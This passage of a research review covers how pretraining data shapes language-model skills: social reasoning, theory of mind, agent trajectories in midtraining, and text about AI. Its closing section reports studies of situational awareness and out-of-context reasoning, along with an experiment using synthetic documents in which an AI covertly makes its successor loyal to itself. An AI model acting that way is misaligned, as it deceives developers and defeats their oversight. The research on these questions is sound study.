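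| Knowledge | MMLU Social Sciences (3,077) | MMLU STEM (3,018) |

A Social IQA question might describe someone who forgot a friend's birthday and ask how the friend will feel. The design should show whether the ability to answer such questions depends on the same pretraining text as knowledge of social science.

Equal samples matter because the largest bin has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, and a proportional sample would have included almost nothing from the small bins. But equal samples measure how useful a typical document from each bin is, not how much the whole bin contributed to the model.

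The researchers averaged the scores within each bin and standardised them, so that a bin at +2 is two standard deviations above the average bin for that benchmark. Averaging again over topics gives a score for each format:

| Benchmark | Highest-scoring formats | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | Customer support (+1.07), documentation (+0.44), FAQ (+0.35) | News articles (−0.62) |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Documentation (+2.40), academic writing (+1.10), legal notices (+1.08) | News articles (−1.02) |
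| ARC-Challenge | Documentation (+1.97), academic writing (+0.66), truncated pages (+0.56) | Comment sections (−0.68) |
| MMLU STEM | Documentation (+2.29), legal notices (+1.24), academic writing (+0.57) | News articles (−0.75) |

The topics "literature" and "social life" scored above average for Social IQA and below average for the other three benchmarks. Q&A forums also scored well for Social IQA. Matlin and colleagues conclude that social reasoning draws on narrative and interpersonal writing, while the other three benchmarks draw on technical and expository text.

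### How much depends on one bin

The bin labeled customer support about literature has the highest score for Social IQA, +16.0. Despite its name, it mostly holds short questions and answers from book clubs, averaging 245 words. It scored −7.31 for MMLU Social Sciences, −5.75 for MMLU STEM and −1.92 for ARC-Challenge.

This bin has about 34,000 documents in the whole corpus. They contain roughly 10 million tokens, or one in every 200,000 tokens of the classified text. The bin can hardly explain much of the model's social skill, however useful each document is. TrackStar also gives extra weight to very short texts, which may have inflated the score.

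The bin has a large effect on the summary figures too. Literature is the topic that leans most towards Social IQA when compared with ARC-Challenge, with a gap of 0.91. Each topic's score averages 24 bins, so the book-club bin alone contributes

(16.00 + 1.92) / 24 ≈ 0.75.

Without it, the gap for literature would be about 0.17, which is smaller than the gap of 0.48 for education and jobs.

The claim that social reasoning has an unusual profile is better supported. Across all 576 bins, Matlin and colleagues report that Social IQA scores correlate with those for the other three benchmarks at only 0.06 to 0.22, while those three correlate with each other at 0.53 to 0.86. (The paper also gives the second range as 0.76 to 0.86, but only the wider range fits its other figures.) A single bin at +16 accounts for 16²/576, or 44%, of the variance in the Social IQA profile. Excluding that bin raises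 Social IQA's correlations to about 0.35 to 0.37, so it still differs from the other benchmarks, but by less.

The split between social and scientific benchmarks is also sharper for reasoning than for knowledge. The largest topic gap is 0.91 for the reasoning pair, from the book-club bin, and 0.63 for the knowledge pair. Without that bin, the largest reasoning gap would be 0.67, for travel, which leans towards ARC-Challenge. The two splits would then be almost equal by this measure, although the correlations still suggest a sharper split for reasoning.

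The style of the questions may explain part of the contrast. ARC-Challenge and both MMLU sets consist of exam questions, whereas Social IQA consists of short scenes. A benchmark that tests science through scenes, or social understanding through exam questions, would help separate the effects of style and subject.

The text that supports Social IQA is only partly interpersonal. Of its 20 highest-scoring bins, ten hold conversational or personal writing and ten hold formal text. The bins ranked second to eighth all hold documentation, legal notices or structured data, on subjects such as industry and health, and the ninth holds a forum about social life.

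Ai2 adds in its account of the study that dialogue-rich writing was more influential on both reasoning benchmarks than on the knowledge ones, which might mean that it helps with reasoning in general. But for ARC-Challenge, the book-club bin's score was negative even on the questions the model got right, just less negative than for the two knowledge benchmarks.

### Fiction, and psychology as a subject

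These results are weaker evidence for fiction than they may appear, because the "literature" topic also covers criticism, linguistics, philosophy and the humanities. Stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics belong to the "creative writing" format, which scored close to average for Social IQA. Only one creative-writing bin, on home and hobbies, made the top 20. The largest creative-writing bin, which is classed as literature and holds about 47 billion tokens, was not in the top 20.

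Fiction did slightly better on a sarcasm test, where the model had to pick the sarcastic statement out of a pair. Creative writing and Q&A forums both had a positive influence there, but the test has only 178 questions and the model got just 57.9% of them right.

The method may also underestimate what stories contribute. Matlin and colleagues truncated documents when computing gradients, in batches of 1,024 tokens, so the score for a long chapter may reflect only its first few pages. The analysis would then miss what a model learns by connecting distant parts of a novel, such as why a character lied forty pages earlier.

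Psychology has no bin of its own. The nearest measure is MMLU Social Sciences, which includes exam questions on psychology and sociology. Its profile looks much more like those of the science benchmarks than that of Social IQA. Performance on it benefits from documentation and academic writing, which state facts directly.

Writing about people as a subject seems to contribute something different from writing that shows people dealing with each other. A textbook chapter on attachment explains why a small child cries when a parent leaves, which is knowledge that would help with an exam. A forum thread in which a tired father asks what to do about the crying, one stranger sympathises and another tells him off shows how people react when someone asks for help.

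If that is right, removing psychology textbooks from pretraining would lower exam scores but might leave a model's everyday social sense largely intact. This is only a prediction, because Matlin and colleagues didn't remove any textbooks. Their unlearning experiments also don't confirm the attribution results for social-science knowledge.

### What happened when the model forgot

To check the map, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn the 200 documents in a topic that had most influence on a benchmark. For comparison, they made another copy unlearn randomly chosen documents from the same topic. They did this for all 24 topics, three times each, which gave 72 pairs per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it forgot the influential documents:

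| Benchmark | Median extra loss (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The result is clear for Social IQA, where the original model scored 80.3%. For MMLU STEM, the difference was significant on one test but not on another. The effect on MMLU Social Sciences was not significant, and for ARC-Challenge the influential documents did slightly less damage than the random ones.

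The size of the random sets is uncertain. The paper describes both sets as the same size, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), an interactive page for the study, lists the random sets as having 1,000 documents. The Social IQA result is probably more impressive if the larger number is right, because forgetting more text would normally do more harm.

This comparison tests whether TrackStar can pick out the important documents within a topic, not whether literature matters more than, say, transport. Matlin and colleagues compared topics in a separate series of experiments, where they made the model unlearn 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. Unlearning education and jobs did the most damage on average and lowered the model's Social IQA score by 2.7 points. Unlearning documents drawn at random from the entire corpus did about as much damage as unlearning most single topics, so it is hard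 to separate the differences between topics from the general harm that unlearning does.

Social IQA scores also seem to fall easily. In another set of runs, aimed at ARC-Challenge, the model lost 0.3 points on that benchmark and 1.8 points on Social IQA. A fall in the Social IQA score alone is therefore poor evidence that the forgotten text was about people. The paired comparison is safer because both copies forget text from the same topic.

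The newest version of the paper repeats the work on two more models: Comma, trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and DCLM-Baseline, trained on a different web corpus. Targeted unlearning was again selective on both, but the map changed with the corpus, so a developer couldn't use the list of bins from Olmo 3 to decide what to remove from another corpus.

Matlin and colleagues also binned only the web pages and PDFs in Dolma 3, leaving out its separate collections of code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia, so their study can't show whether forum threads contribute more to social reasoning than code does. Social IQA is also far from a test of strategic reasoning. The question about the forgotten birthday, for example, asks how the friend feels, and doesn't involve anyone trying to outwit someone else.

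### Theory of mind

An appendix to the study looks at theory of mind, which is closer to strategy. Matlin and colleagues first checked whether Olmo 3 could do several theory-of-mind tests at all, because tracing the source of a skill makes little sense if the model doesn't have it.

| Test | What the questions ask | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | Various theory-of-mind tasks | 64.1% | 33.3% |
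| NegotiationToM | What negotiators want and believe | 43.0% | 20.0% |
| SimpleToM, mental state | Whether a character knows something | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| SimpleToM, behaviour | What the character will do | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| SimpleToM, judgement | Whether an action was reasonable | 45.6% | 50.0% |

The model often identified who knew what, but its predictions of what those people would do were no better than chance. Strategy depends on predicting what people will do. Knowing that a buyer hasn't seen the competing offer doesn't help an agent that can't work out that the buyer will therefore wait.

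On these tests, the link with interpersonal writing mostly disappears. The bins that helped most consistently across the social tests were formal, led by documentation on politics and on crime and law. They generally helped on the science benchmarks too. The language in the top 20 bins for the main group of social tests was less social and less emotional than in the average bin.

The book-club bin had a positive score on all six tests in that group, averaging +4.7. But customer support about history and geography had a negative score on all six, averaging −9.3, and there is no obvious reason why such pages would make a model worse at inferring what people think. Some of these extreme scores may be artefacts of small, repetitive bins.

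Unlearning provided clearer evidence. Matlin and colleagues made the model forget documents about social life, such as family, friends and relationships, then tested it on three parts of ToMBench: taking a hint, recognising a faux pas, and explaining why a character said something that wasn't literally true. After adjusting for the general harm of unlearning, accuracy fell by 24.4 points, with a 95% interval of 10.8 to 38.0. On the paper's primary measure, the drop was 12.3 points. Forgetting documents about science and technology had almost no effect on the same questions.

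These figures come from three tasks with three training runs each, and the model's scores on several ToMBench tasks were already too close to the ceiling to measure well. Attribution also failed to predict the result, since the ranking of topics by influence score was unrelated to their ranking by damage when forgotten. Forgetting social life did the most damage, but its influence score was only middling, so someone using only the TrackStar map to choose which text to remove would have overlooked it.

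Performance on simple false-belief questions, such as "where will Sally look?", was unaffected. This matters for safety because deception requires the model to track what its target wrongly believes. Tact and the tracking of false beliefs may depend on different text, so a developer who removed writing about social life might get a model that was worse at taking hints but just as good at tracking false beliefs.

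### Keeping track of who saw what

A model has to track what is true in a story before it can track a character's false belief about it. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) separated the two with a program that generates stories from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a secret. After each action, the program updates the state of the world and each character's beliefs. If Beth salts an apple while Anne is out of the room, it records that the apple is salted and that Anne doesn't know. It can also add a hidden witness, so that Diane knows about the salt but Beth doesn't know that Diane knows.

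Because the program keeps these records, it can write questions and correct answers without a language model. It then searches for plots that lead a chosen model to answer incorrectly. Some questions may need theory of mind because their answers depend on which character the question is about. Others have the same answer for every character and only require the model to track the facts.

| Model | Answer depends on the character | Answer is the same for everyone |
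|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 31% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45% | 26% |

The models did worse on the questions that should have been easier. The program had picked these stories because the models failed on them, so the figures are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary stories, and newer models presumably do much better. Still, in many apparent failures of theory of mind, the models had failed to remember where things were.

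Code may be an indirect source of theory of mind, since Kim and colleagues found signs that training on it improves the tracking of changing states. That could help a model keep track of an object in a false-belief story. Petty and colleagues' models, however, got worse at understanding what speakers implied as the share of code in their training data rose. The two results are compatible if false-belief tasks mostly require tracking states and understanding hints does not.

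Sclar and colleagues also argue that ordinary text gives models too little practice at tracking differing beliefs. Their program randomly generated 1,000 plots for each of several settings, and in every setting at least 78% of the plots contained no question on which the characters' beliefs differed. Of the individual questions, 91 to 95% had the same answer for every character. The researchers suspect that differing beliefs are similarly rare in much training text, such as news.

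Random plots are a poor model of fiction, however, because stories depend on characters knowing different things, and writers arrange this deliberately. For example, one sister may read a letter that the other doesn't learn about for six chapters. Fiction could therefore be unusually rich in the practice that models need, but Sclar and colleagues didn't measure how often real novels or conversations provide it.

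They tested whether such practice matters by fine-tuning five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same number of stories, varying the share that required theory of mind from 0% to 100%. Performance on ToMi, a standard false-belief test, depended heavily on that share, and they concluded that training should include as many such stories as possible. The comparison used a fixed budget, but it only tested fine-tuning, and pretraining might dilute the effect.

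A full round of fine-tuning on about 80,000 questions raised the ToMi score from 68% to 95%, and the score on Hi-ToM, a harder test of nested beliefs, from 30% to 59%. Both tests use stories much like the training ones. The model gained 6 points on BigToM and none on FANToM, which uses long conversations. The training examples were short, so the difference in length may explain the FANToM result. The model's score on the MMLU exam fell by 2 points. It evidently learned to keep track of who believes what in one kind of story, which is useful but narrower than understanding people.

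### Taking out "know" and "believe"

Researchers could also divide text about people by vocabulary. One proposed experiment would train a model on text without words such as "know" and "believe" and test whether it still acquires theory of mind. It might, because training a model to predict the next word rewards inferring mental states even when the text doesn't name them. For example, if a character hides a letter whenever her husband comes in, working out what she doesn't want him to know makes it easier to predict what she will do next.

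Hu and colleagues mention one theory of human mind-reading in which people infer mental states directly from observable features, without any theory of how minds work. A model could similarly use words such as "thinks" as a shortcut. Stating in a story what a character "thinks" can change how models answer a false-belief question, and at least some of this effect arises during pretraining.

The experiment would be hard to interpret because deleting every sentence with a mental-state term could remove a lot of other text. Matlin and colleagues counted about 5 such terms per 1,000 words in their sample. If sentences average 20 words, the deletion would remove up to a tenth of the corpus, and up to almost a third of the text in forums about social life, where the rate is three times as high. A fall in the score might then reflect the loss of the conversations rather than the mental-state terms.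 A second model, trained on the same documents with as many randomly chosen sentences deleted, would control for this.

The test would have to change too, because a model that has never seen the word "believe" can't answer a question about what Sally believes. Researchers could instead ask where Sally will look, or they could first teach the model the missing words with a short round of fine-tuning that includes no stories about false beliefs.

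### Negotiation and strategic games

There is some evidence that theory of mind helps in negotiation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.2 wrote example negotiations in which each move came with explicit reasoning labeled INFER and ANTICIPATE. A model fine-tuned on these examples in several domains scored 0.525 on negotiation, compared with 0.495 for a model fine-tuned on ordinary examples.

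The gain is modest, and the examples with explicit reasoning also contained more text. Longer solutions alone improved LIMO's reasoning on subjects it hadn't been fine-tuned on, so a fair comparison would give the other examples an equal amount of reasoning about something else, such as the value of the goods. The experiment suggests that a model bargains better when it reasons about the other side, but it took place entirely after pretraining, so it can't show which texts taught the model to reason this way.

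Social practice may also help outside social tasks. MARO, a method that trains models through social interaction, raised mathematics scores as well. A social domain may therefore contribute more than social skills, but this result also comes from training after pretraining, and practicing interaction differs from reading about it.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes novels, conversations or game transcripts from pretraining and then measures negotiation, persuasion or strategic gameplay. Zhao and colleagues' unlearning study is the closest for books, but its benchmarks didn't include bargaining.

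An experiment to separate the effects of fiction and conversation would need at least four models with equal token budgets: one trained on everything, one without fiction, one without conversation, and one without either. Comparing the fourth with the others would show whether fiction and conversation can substitute for each other. Transcripts of games such as Diplomacy, in which players make promises and keep or break them, would be worth testing separately because, although rare, they show what a player said, what the others believed and what the player did next.

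After identical fine-tuning, each model would bargain against the same fixed opponent, with and without instructions to bluff. The models would have to be fairly large, since Liu and colleagues' billion-parameter models scored close to chance even on Social IQA. To use less compute, the experiment could start from a public Olmo 3 checkpoint and vary only the midtraining text, though all four models would then already have been trained on many stories and arguments.

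## What records of agents using tools contribute

Code, proofs and novels mostly show finished work. An agent has to act before it knows the outcome, read the result and adjust. For example, an agent fixing a bug might open the wrong file, run a test, read the error message and try again. A trajectory is the record of all these steps. Olmo 3 was first trained on trajectories during fine-tuning, but several developers now add them earlier, in midtraining or at the end of pretraining.

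### Where the records come from

*Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a software repository is only the end state of a long process of planning, debugging and revision. Some of that process survives in issue discussions, change histories and build logs, but these are often too long for ordinary pretraining. The Nvidia study *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) notes that models are typically pretrained on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while a repository or its history can run to hundreds of thousands. It adds that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no interactions between agents and tools.

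Developers therefore make the records themselves. Zeng and colleagues started from about 300,000 GitHub repositories and had a language model invent a development history for each one. In these histories, a main agent plans the project and helper agents write one file each, after reading the files it depends on. Software then replaces the invented file contents with the real ones, so every history ends in a real program. But the agents have no tool for running code, and each helper writes the final version of its file straight away, so the histories show only work that succeeds, like the plans that ByteDance reconstructed from scientific papers.

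Yandex used several other sources for its Alice model, which *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes:

- Multi-step text. A language model turns a written procedure into tool calls and replies. A guide to rebooking a missed train, for instance, could become a search for later trains, a fare check and a booking.
- Synthetic environments. Software generates small working applications, each with a database, tools, tasks and a scoring checklist. Agents then attempt each task four times, which gave Yandex 7 billion tokens of trajectories. Covering more subject areas helped more than adding similar tasks in the same areas.
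- Search puzzles. The software follows a chain of up to ten links between people, places or things on different web pages, then writes a question that an agent can answer only by retracing the chain. Yandex made 10,000 questions and about a billion tokens of trajectories this way.
- Earlier reinforcement learning. The model's own attempts at tasks become training text for a later model.

Models can also learn bad habits from recorded attempts. Nvidia's team removed attempts in which the agent found the solution in the repository's later history or on the internet, along with unfinished attempts and repetitive loops. It saved the best of the remaining attempts for fine-tuning and used the others in midtraining.

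### Yandex's reasoning stage

Yandex pretrained its model on 17.5 trillion tokens, extended the length of text it could handle, and then trained it on another 280 billion tokens of reasoning traces and agent data. The Alice AI Team gave the models from before and after this last stage the same agent fine-tuning and compared them:

| Test | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 31.0 | 54.2 |
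| VitaBench (dealing with users and services) | 15.7 | 23.6 |
| DeepPlanning, travel | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 67.8 | 69.2 |

Every score rose, and software work improved by far the most. But the stage combined reasoning traces, agent data and 280 billion tokens of extra training, so the comparison can't show how much of the 23-point gain came from trajectories.

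The team also tried the reasoning stage without any tool-use data. After the same agent fine-tuning, the resulting model did substantially worse on most agent tests than one built on a Qwen base model. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the two models differ in nearly everything and the Qwen model may have had agent data of its own. The gap narrowed substantially when the team added data from multi-step text and synthetic environments, and Yandex's model matched or beat the Qwen one on some tasks. This improvement is more useful evidence that reasoning traces don't replace practice with tools, though the team published no figures for this experiment.

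It did publish figures for two of the sources. Adding the search trajectories raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, by about 3 points. Adding software-engineering data, which included both trajectories and examples made without an interactive agent, raised a software-engineering score by 3 points and an internal proxy test by 7. These gains are much smaller than 23 points, so reasoning traces may account for much of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified, unless the separate experiments used much less data than the final stage.

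### Nvidia's test with and without traces

Singhal and colleagues isolated the effect of agent traces more cleanly. Their midtraining mix is mostly material that programmers produce in their ordinary work. About 41% is proposed code changes with their discussions, 20% is whole repositories, and another 20% repeats pretraining data so that the model doesn't forget it. Agent traces make up 10%, and the rest is long documents, change histories and logs.

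They midtrained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens of this mix, and another on 100 billion tokens without the traces. They then gave both copies and the original the same long round of fine-tuning on agent tasks. The last column of the table shows the average SWE-bench Verified score across six harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Verified, six harnesses |
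|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 | 48.1 |
| Without traces | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 | 49.9 |
| With traces | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 | 59.8 |

The traces account for 3.0 of the 3.8 points gained on SWE-bench Verified, although they were only a tenth of the text. Both midtraining runs had the same budget, so the run without traces presumably had other text in their place, which would make this a fixed-budget substitution. But each result comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

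The other text taught different skills. In a shorter experiment, filling half the mix with change histories let the model reconstruct 29.8% of files exactly from their edits, up from 1.3%. This task requires tracking a changing state, which is one way code is supposed to help agents. Yet the mix without traces, which included some change histories, raised the SWE-bench Verified score by less than a point.

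A longer run of 500 billion tokens raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.7% to 64.5% and on SWE-bench Multilingual from 55.8% to 62.8%. With a 120-billion-parameter model and 280 billion tokens, the score on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, rose from 11.7% to 15.7%, but the scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro fell by 1 to 2 points. The team didn't test whether longer pretraining or fine-tuning with the same number of tokens would have done as well.

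### Training on actions but not on replies

Trajectories raise a question that other domains don't. Much of the text in them is tool output, such as the contents of a file or a page of test results, which the agent reads but never has to write. Ordinary next-token training would teach the model to predict that as well. The alternative is to mask it, so that the loss becomes

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ,

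where mₜ is 1 for tokens that the agent wrote and 0 for tokens that came from a tool. The model still sees the tool output when it predicts the agent's next action.

In Nvidia's experiments, a model midtrained with masking scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.5% for one midtrained without it and given the same fine-tuning. These scores are lower than those in the table because both models used an earlier fine-tuning recipe. Singhal and colleagues suggest that predicting long, noisy outputs may take capacity away from learning what to do.

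*ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes an open 7-billion-parameter model midtrained without masking, so every token counts in the loss. The team also splits general trajectories into separate examples, each giving the situation so far and the next action. Agent data rises from 1.5% to 3.3% of the mix as the training texts get longer. The team didn't compare its method with masking, so it is unclear whether the 10-point penalty would appear in a mix with so little agent data.

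### Practising an agent's pattern on ordinary code

If trajectories are scarce, a more common kind of data might teach the same skill. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose function calls as a substitute. A program passes values to a function, code elsewhere computes a result, and the program continues using that result. An agent similarly calls a tool, gets a reply and continues from there.

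They took 968 Python repositories and looked for functions that were fairly complex but that a reader could work out from the surrounding code. They hid the body of each function and trained models to write a short explanation followed by the missing code. The data came to 2.6 billion tokens and contained no agent trajectories. Each model then went through an existing agent fine-tuning recipe:

| Model | Fine-tuning recipe | SWE-bench Verified without infilling | With infilling |
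|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | R2E-Gym | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | SWE-Smith | 12.3 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | R2E-Gym | 26.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | SWE-Lego | 31.8 | 35.0 |

A gain of about 3 points is useful, but the baseline may be weak. R2E-Gym reported 19.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model without infilling, which is higher than Wang and colleagues' 17.8% with it. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a model on the same amount of ordinary code for comparison. Averaged over two versions of SWE-bench, hiding random functions added 0.8 points, while hiding carefully chosen ones added 2.4. About half of the 2.4-point gain remained when they left out the explanations, which a stronger model had written.

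The effects on general tool use are more debatable. For the 14-billion-parameter model, agent fine-tuning alone lowered the BFCL score from 23.2% to 15.8%, while infilling followed by the same fine-tuning gave 18.2%. On τ-bench, fine-tuning alone lowered the score from 5.7% to 3.4%, while adding infilling first raised it to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues call this direct evidence that function calls and tool calls share a structure. But even with infilling, the BFCL score stayed below the original 23.2%, so infilling may mainly have limited the damage from fine-tuning.

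The kinds of bug the model learned to fix are better evidence. On 88 tasks that required changes to several functions in the same file, success rose from 13.6% to 22.7%. On tasks that required changing one function, it rose by only 2.1 points, and tasks spread over several files didn't benefit more than others. This fits the training data, in which the hidden functions were always in one file, and suggests that the skill is fairly specific.

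Reconstructed development histories had a smaller effect. Zeng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on another 20 billion tokens, filling 12% of the mix with either raw code or the invented histories and keeping the rest the same. On APTBench, which breaks an agent's work into questions that a base model can answer, the histories raised the average from 29.0% to 30.1%. A version with more polished reasoning scored 29.7%. Scores for open-ended research plans fell from 16.1% with raw code to 13.4% with the histories and 10.4% with the polished version. The histories contain few mistakes, so they may not teach a model much about planning.

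### A controlled study of planning

All these experiments started with models that had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, some of which may have taught them to plan. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training small models from scratch in an invented world. The agent must make a target item by combining materials according to recipes, which it must have learned in training. One task, making a "starquench vial", requires two intermediate products, one of which requires two more, and so on down to the materials in the agent's inventory. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, middle tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks at least 9. The test tasks use familiar items in new combinations.

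The first experiment compared two forms of the same correct trajectories. In one, the agent only names the materials to combine. In the other, it first works backwards from the goal, stating which products it needs, which recipes make them and what it already has. Writing out these intermediate states raised average success from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks, by 39 points on medium-length tasks and by 46 points on long ones. Models that only named the materials learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower score.

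This need not conflict with Nvidia's finding that predicting tool outputs does harm. Men and colleagues' models predict only the consequences that matter to the plan, in a compact form, while Nvidia's unmasked model had to predict whole files and logs.

The next experiment tested whether a model can combine short skills into a long plan on its own. All the models had the same number of training steps. The table shows the share of tasks they solved in at least one of eight attempts:

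| Trajectories in training | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 93.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Short, plus 5% of the middle ones | 93.8% | 51.9% | 1.3% |
| Short, plus half of the middle ones | 93.8% | 54.6% | 1.5% |
| Short and middle, plus 5% of the long ones | 91.3% | 47.3% | 11.5% |

Training on all the middle trajectories raised average success on middle tasks to 87.7%, but the model still solved only 2.7% of long tasks within eight attempts. With half of the long trajectories added, it solved 78.5%.

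Even models that knew every recipe therefore needed examples of chaining recipes together, and a few examples made a large difference. But practice on medium-length tasks hardly helped with long ones, so the models mostly learned to plan about as far ahead as the examples in their training data required.

Including flawed trajectories greatly reduced success. Men and colleagues mixed four careful planning styles with careless ones, in which the agent picks materials without working anything out and often picks the wrong ones. Average success across all task lengths was 79.3% with careful trajectories only, 26.1% with equal numbers of careful and careless styles, and 15.2% with twice as many careless styles as careful ones. Long tasks suffered most because early mistakes use up the limited number of steps.

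This doesn't mean that developers should remove every mistake. In the careless trajectories, the agent guesses repeatedly instead of noticing and correcting its errors. These trajectories also leave out the reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the harm of wrong actions from the harm of missing reasoning. Nvidia's team includes trajectories partly to teach recovery from failure, which records without failures can't show.

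### New skill or easier access to old skill

Trajectories could raise a model's score by teaching it new skills, or by making it easier for the model to use skills it had already learned from other text. The difference matters to anyone who wants to limit a capability, because in the second case leaving out the trajectories would only hide the skill.

One way to distinguish new skill from better use of existing skill is to test the model from before training with a worked example in the prompt. Before Yandex's reasoning stage, the model solved 37.1% of LiveCodeBench problems within five attempts, and afterwards it solved 80.9%. With one worked example in the prompt, the figures were 63.1% and 69.0%. The example reduced the gain from 44 points to 6, so most of the improvement probably came from better use of existing skill. This result is for programming problems, but the same check would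 work for agent tasks.

Testing a model on the same bugs with a different harness helps separate new skill from easier access to existing skill, because only the tools change. Nvidia's model without midtraining fixed 59.7% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs through a harness called OpenHands but only 42.1% through Codex, so it evidently had skill that it couldn't use with Codex. Midtraining with traces raised the Codex score by 19.0 points, to 61.1%, and the OpenHands score by 3.8 points. Most of the Codex gain therefore looks like easier access. The smaller OpenHands gain is a better estimate of new skill, though it may also include smoother use of that harness.

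In Nvidia's 500-billion-token run, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose from 72.2% to 75.0%. Singhal and colleagues take such gains as a sign that the model can solve more tasks, not just the same ones more reliably. But three attempts can easily miss a task that the model solves only occasionally, so the gain could also come from greater reliability.

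A model that fails a task in eight attempts may still have the skills it needs, as Men and colleagues found. Their model trained mostly on careless trajectories solved no long tasks in eight attempts. They then trained it further on short tasks from one of the three invented subject areas, with a teacher model grading each token of its attempts. Afterwards it solved 8.3% of long tasks across all three areas. The extra training included no recipes from the other two areas, so the model must have learned those in pretraining. The model trained only on short tasks had also scored zero on long ones, but it lacked the skill because it had never seen a long plan.

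If traces only make existing abilities easier to access, their advantage should shrink as all the models get more fine-tuning. In Nvidia's experiment, tripling the fine-tuning from 33 to 100 billion tokens had this effect on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the advantage fell from 8.4 points to 2.5. It did not on SWE-bench Verified, where the advantage grew from 1.8 points to 3.0, a change small enough to be noise.

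## What text about AI contributes, and what reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining corpora contain a lot of writing about AI, including research papers on training and testing language models, news stories, forum arguments, and novels in which a ship's computer turns on its crew. Unlike code or mathematics, this text describes the kind of system that is learning from it. It could supply facts that a model needs for situational awareness. It could also change the model's behaviour, if the model learns to act like the AIs it describes. Researchers have mostly tested the effect on behaviour, so there is far more evidence about propensity than about capability.

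### Acting on a description

Both possibilities depend on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model learns a fact during training and later acts on it without the fact appearing in the prompt. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested this with seven invented chatbots, each with one habit. For example, Pangolin always answered in German, and Aardvark responded to the name of a country with its calling code. The researchers fine-tuned base models on descriptions of these habits, but not on any example replies. They then had the models answer a question such as "What's the weather like today?" as Pangolin, without first reasoning step by step. A model passed if it replied in German.

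The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 failed after training on 300 copies of each description but succeeded after training on 300 paraphrases. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". The models did this only some of the time. Larger models did better on both versions.

The need for paraphrases suggests that the number of tokens in a domain is a poor guide to what a model can do with its content. A fact about AI testing may affect a model's behaviour if it appears in different words across many papers, posts and code comments, but have no effect if it appears only on one page that is copied many times.

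Acting on descriptions is only a building block of situational awareness. Under Berglund and colleagues' definition, a model must also know how developers build and test models like it, recognise which stage of that process it is in, and know that these facts apply to itself. They illustrate the last requirement with Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading a news story about Brad Pitt without realising that it is about him. Papers and code could clearly teach a model how developers test models. It is less obvious what would teach it that it is a model itself, because pretraining rewards predicting human documents rather than making accurate statements about oneself. In 2023, the researchers couldn't say whether pretraining or later training would matter more.

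### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

To see whether text about AI changes behaviour, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Only the text about AI was meant to differ:

- The baseline model had the ordinary amount.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents about AI or about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. These made up about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeats of other documents took their place.
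- The third model had the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI takes a misaligned action, meaning one that goes against what its developers or users want.
- The fourth had the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI takes the aligned action instead.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. Language models wrote synthetic documents about scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect carries over. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training:

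| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

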